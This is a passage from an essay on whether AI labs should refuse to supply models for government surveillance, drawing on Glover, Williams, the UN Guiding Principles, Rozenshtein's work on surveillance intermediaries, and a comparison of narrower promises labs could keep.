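A promise that cannot be fully enforced is usually worth keeping if it concerns the company's own conduct, because the company can keep it whatever its customers do. A promise about customers' conduct is worth less, and how much less depends on how much a refusal hinders the buyer. Until Congress passes something like Slotkin's ban, a supplier's refusal is one of the few obstacles to the officer's search for the mosque's visitors, though a weak one if another supplier will run the search.

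### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the excuse that if one person refuses to do something wrong, somebody else will do it. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the country shouldn't be doing the research but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover observes that the same excuse would cover almost any wicked act, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

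Glover separately considers the claim that one person's act makes only a small difference. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, and that this share is still one lunch.

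Labs could easily reason like the bandits, since each new model may make surveillance only slightly cheaper. By Glover's principle, each lab is responsible for its share of the drop in cost. But the principle doesn't help when an agency needs only one model and has several to choose from, because one lab's refusal may then change nothing, as with the scientist.

In such cases, Glover considers the side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses can do more useful research, and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals can also start a "spiral", in which each one makes the next more likely. Glover thinks an obscure scientist's refusal may have little such effect, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. He writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

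A leading lab is more like Russell than the obscure scientist. Within weeks of Anthropic's public refusal, OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause and Slotkin introduced her bill. But OpenAI's critics probably deserve much of the credit for the stronger clause, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may have frightened other suppliers, so a public refusal could also discourage others from refusing.

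Glover doesn't think fairness always defeats the excuse. He thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others have to push harder, but not to skip an election that your party will win anyway. Labs resemble the people pushing the car. If one lab takes a contract that the others have turned down, holding out becomes more expensive for them because they have lost the business to a rival.

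Glover accepts the excuse when side effects are too weak. He rejects what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that lies may rule the world but not with my help, because it can let one person avoid taking part in a wrong while other people are harmed. Refusing to give an agency a better model could cause this kind of harm, since the older model would wrongly flag more people.

Bernard Williams, whom Glover was partly answering, had described a harder case, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* reproduces. George is an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. He opposes chemical warfare, but an older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches it. If George declines, the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who counts only results, would tell him to accept. Williams doubts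 that this is right, because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do.

A lab could use George's situation to argue that it should sell, because an agency is better off with a careful supplier than a careless one. That argument has some force for OpenAI if it really controls the filters on its service. It had much less force for Anthropic under its old Pentagon terms, because George could at least work slowly, while Anthropic could neither see what the military did with Claude nor slow it down.

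Williams's idea of special responsibility also gives more support to a promise not to build surveillance systems than to a promise about how a model is used, because when a lab's engineers write a tracking system, the lab itself is acting.

### What a refusal costs the buyer

The excuse that someone else will supply the product assumes that the replacement is as good, cheap and quick, but replacements can vary. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the human rights institute IHRB, cites the Guardian's allegation that Microsoft provided Israeli military intelligence units with an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, during the war. Suppose an agency wants the same amount of custom work and its first-choice supplier refuses.

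- Money: the replacement's engineers don't know the system and need 25% more time. At the same hourly rate, this adds $2.5 million.
- Delay: twenty engineers do about 3,000 hours of work a month, so the original job would have taken 6.3 months. The replacement takes 7.9 months, plus three months for the agency to find and vet it. The agency gets its system about 4.6 months late.
- Quality: this depends on the replacement. If the new system raises twice as many false alarms, the agency has to pay for the extra checking or punish more innocent people.

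Only the 19,000 hours and the $10 million come from a report. Still, the refusal costs the agency far more than being refused an ordinary API account, which it could replace in days at about the same price. Withholding only the newest model would cost the agency an amount in between, roughly $510,000 by the earlier estimate, before an open model catches up.

Even the longer delay gives people limited protection. The agency can store its million daily calls and process the backlog later, for about $700,000 at the earlier prices. The delay would help people planning a demonstration during those months, because the police would learn of it too late. But the government could still punish someone for an old conversation once it had processed the calls.

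A rich intelligence service can cope with all of this. A poorer one may not be able to hire twenty engineers, so a refusal to do custom work could stop some projects. The excuse is therefore weaker for work that needs the supplier's own staff than for cheap general-purpose access.

### Responsibility when the outcome is the same

A supplier may share responsibility for an abuse even if its refusal would have changed nothing. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved:

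- It causes harm through its own conduct. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a guide from a business consultancy, gives the example of a security company that designs an AI surveillance tool and uses it on dissidents. The company has to stop and provide a remedy to the people affected.
- It contributes by helping or encouraging someone else to do harm. An example from OHCHR, the UN human rights office, is financing a construction project that will involve forced evictions. The company has to end its own part, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help provide a remedy.
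- It is directly linked to harm through its products or business partners, without having contributed. BSR's example is a general-purpose chatbot whose robust safeguards somebody breaks to spread disinformation. The developer should use its influence to reduce the harm but doesn't owe a remedy. If it has no influence and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship.

The principles aren't legally binding on companies, but they address the excuse about substitution. OHCHR explains that a company can be directly linked to an abuse without having caused any of it. Having little influence over the abuser limits what the company can do but doesn't remove its responsibility.

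A company that supplies general-purpose AI will be directly linked to many harms, so being linked to one is a fairly mild accusation. Guidance from the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, acknowledges that such a company may be linked to harms caused by hundreds or thousands of customers, and recommends starting where the risks are most significant.

A more serious charge is that the supplier contributed to the harm. BSR takes several tests for this from a UN project on technology companies. A supplier may be contributing if it customises a product in ways that make misuse more likely, provides a component that proves critical to the harm, or fails to act on harm it knew or should have known about.

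By these tests, the lab behind DHS's tip summaries is probably only linked to a rights violation, if sorting tips violates anyone's rights at all. Microsoft was much closer to contributing to one in Israel, if its engineers did customise its cloud for Unit 8200. IHRB argues that Microsoft's first review cleared the company partly because the best-informed employees were the least forthcoming. That may explain the mistake, but a company can hardly claim it had no way to find out what its own staff knew.

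Anthropic would also be closer to contributing if an agency used Claude Gov for abusive surveillance, because it adapted those models for intelligence customers. Analysing foreign intelligence isn't abusive in itself. Mali is a harder case, because Claude wrote much of the surveillance platform there but Anthropic had no agreement with the intelligence service. Whether Anthropic contributed depends largely on whether its safeguards were good enough. Each case a lab publishes makes it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

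Under the "should have known" test, a lab also can't escape responsibility by putting its model where the lab can't see the customer's requests. Criminal complicity is much narrower. According to the UN commentary, most international case law requires "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement" that has a substantial effect on a crime. Selling an ordinary API account to a customer who lies about its purpose wouldn't normally qualify.

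### Can suppliers check a state?

In *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that technology companies already limit government spying. The title refers to companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold data that agencies want. They resist by insisting on proper procedure and going to court, designing products that are harder to spy on, and rallying lawmakers and the public. In 2016, for example, Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's iPhone.

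Such fights are less common than cooperation. *Developments in the Law* (2018), in the Harvard Law Review, reports that in six months Google received 16,823 government requests about 33,709 accounts, and Twitter received 2,111 about 4,594 accounts. Each company handed over at least some information for about 80% of requests. Many requests may have been proper, and a company can narrow a request before it complies, so this rate doesn't show that the companies gave in easily. But it suggests that they mostly made agencies follow the rules rather than stopping them.

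Berger extends Rozenshtein's argument to Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200. The unit had failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Berger thinks the resulting criticism gave it strong reasons to spy more, and that neither its superiors nor the courts were likely to restrain it. A company outside the security establishment doesn't face the same pressure.

He also notes that the supplier is in a weaker position here than in the usual dispute, where a government needs data that the company already holds. Unit 8200 chose to put its own recordings on Microsoft's computers. Only Google can hand over the contents of a Google account, but several companies can store or summarise a recording. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move to another cloud, and the Pentagon replaced Claude. A supplier of general-purpose models therefore has influence mainly before the sale and while the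 customer is looking for a replacement.

Berger asks whether Microsoft objected to its cloud's role in the programme or to the programme itself. If it objected to the programme, should it also worry about the government's use of Word, Excel and Windows?

In principle, a promise not to build surveillance should cover Excel, because an agency that ranks callers by disloyalty could be adding up the scores there. But withdrawing Excel would disrupt the payroll office and achieve almost nothing, since the agency could switch to a free spreadsheet in an afternoon.

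If the agency were refused a language model, it would replace it with another model rather than with human listeners, who would cost over a million dollars a day. A small language model is therefore already rather like Excel in being easy to replace. Custom engineering, huge amounts of storage and the newest models are harder to replace, so a supplier that wants its refusals to matter should concentrate on those.

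### Who gave companies the right?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations". She counts both targeting recommendations and the guardrails on a military's use of AI among these determinations. Her objection therefore applies to a lab that loosens its guardrails for the Pentagon as well as to one that refuses to.

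The UN human rights office similarly puts the main duty on governments. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office said in its report to the Human Rights Council's 62nd session that states can't leave AI governance to companies alone. It said states should regulate suppliers, and refrain from or prohibit uses whose risks can't be effectively reduced.

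The usual reply is that a company that declines to sell isn't governing. A builder who turns down a prison contract hasn't changed the sentencing laws, and the government can still hire another builder or do the work itself. The Guiding Principles also give companies their own responsibility, which remains even when a government fails in its duties.

This reply is sound for one supplier among many. It is weaker if only two or three labs can do a job and all of them refuse, because officials might then be unable to do something Congress deliberately allowed. It is weaker still if a supplier cuts off a service an agency already depends on. Berger thinks companies that hold an agency's data should be extremely cautious about cutting off service, and that they have a duty not to end lawful and justified programmes.

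How a company refuses matters too. In Rozenshtein's view, companies strengthen democratic control when they mobilise public opinion and bring Congress and the courts into the dispute, but weaken it when they change their technology so that the government can't use its lawful powers. By that standard, Anthropic's open refusal to sign a contract mostly strengthens democratic control, while training a model to refuse lawful requests without the customer's knowledge would weaken it.

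The objection that refusing imposes an American company's values is weak where officials ignore their own law. If Claude had refused to leave out the warrant check in Mali, it would have been supporting a Malian legal requirement.

### Narrower promises

A lab that can't guarantee the conduct of every customer could still make promises that it can keep. The table compares four.

| Promise | What would count as a breach | Who could notice | Lawful or valuable uses lost |
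|---|---|---|---|
| No custom models for surveillance | The lab's staff train or tune a model to follow or profile identifiable people | The lab's engineers and lawyers; later, reporters who obtain the contract | Better tools for detectives with warrants and for foreign intelligence |
| No deployment the lab can't observe | The model runs where neither the lab nor an agreed auditor can check requests | The lab's engineers; anyone who can read the contract | Work on air-gapped networks; open weights; private services for hospitals and banks |
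| No sales to named kinds of buyer | The lab or its reseller knowingly supplies a listed buyer | Sales and finance staff; resellers; readers of public spending records | All the harmless work those buyers do |
| Publication of every exception | The lab waives a rule for a customer without listing it | The lab's staff and the customer; sometimes outsiders who compare records | Few, though some customers would go elsewhere |

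The promise about custom models is the easiest for a lab to keep, because its own employees would have to break it, and the lab can discipline them. IHRB reports that after Microsoft's investigators found possible breaches of its code of ethics in Israel, the general manager there left and Microsoft put the Israeli business under its French office. This promise would also hinder a determined buyer the most, as the example of the 19,000 hours suggests.

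The word "surveillance" weakens the promise, because a lab could call its product an intelligence-analysis model and claim that it had kept its word. A better promise would name the tasks, ruling out training data, tests and engineering help for following, identifying or profiling individuals. A lab could make an exception for searches a judge has approved, so that detectives looking for a kidnapper could still get help.

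Outsiders would have trouble checking whether such a promise is kept. The Intercept needed a lawsuit to obtain the document about "minimal refusal rates". A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then promised the reporters a full account of how the Pentagon had come to release it, but later stopped answering them.

A ban on deployments that the lab can't observe would be clear but would have serious drawbacks. It would have kept Claude off the classified networks where Anthropic couldn't see its use, and so prevented all the translation and logistics work Claude did there. If the ban applied to everyone, it would end open weights and force hospitals to let a lab check patients' records. A lab could limit the promise to police, military and intelligence customers and accept a security-cleared auditor as the observer. Even then, an auditor who reads a transcript may not be able to tell whose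 call it was.

Refusing named kinds of buyer, such as interior ministries in countries without independent courts, relies on information that suppliers are more likely to have. But BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels* warns that companies selling through partners often don't fully know who buys their products. The lab would have to apply the ban to its resellers and make them report their customers. The lab would still miss a buyer who used a front company, or a private consultant like the one in Bamako.

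Banning a whole category of customers can also block useful work. An intelligence agency may use a model to protect hospitals from hackers, and a police force may use one to translate for a trafficking victim. Banning only units with a record of abuse would allow more of this work, but the lab would need to keep the list up to date and defend its choices.

Publishing every exception would prevent the fewest lawful uses. OpenAI could list each police force it approves, and Anthropic could list each government contract that relaxes its usual rules. A useful entry would give the rule the lab waived, the purpose, the remaining limits and an end date. The Guiding Principles already call on companies whose work poses severe human rights risks to report formally, giving outsiders enough information to judge the response without revealing legitimate commercial secrets.

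For classified contracts, a lab might be able to publish only the number of exceptions and the rules involved. The public would still know that a ban on tracking people had, say, twelve exceptions. Outsiders could not easily discover a thirteenth, but the lab's employees could, and they would have a published count to compare it with. OHCHR also recommends public registers of the AI systems that governments use. If a police force's register named a model that its maker had never listed as approved for police work, a reporter could find the discrepancy without seeing any requests.
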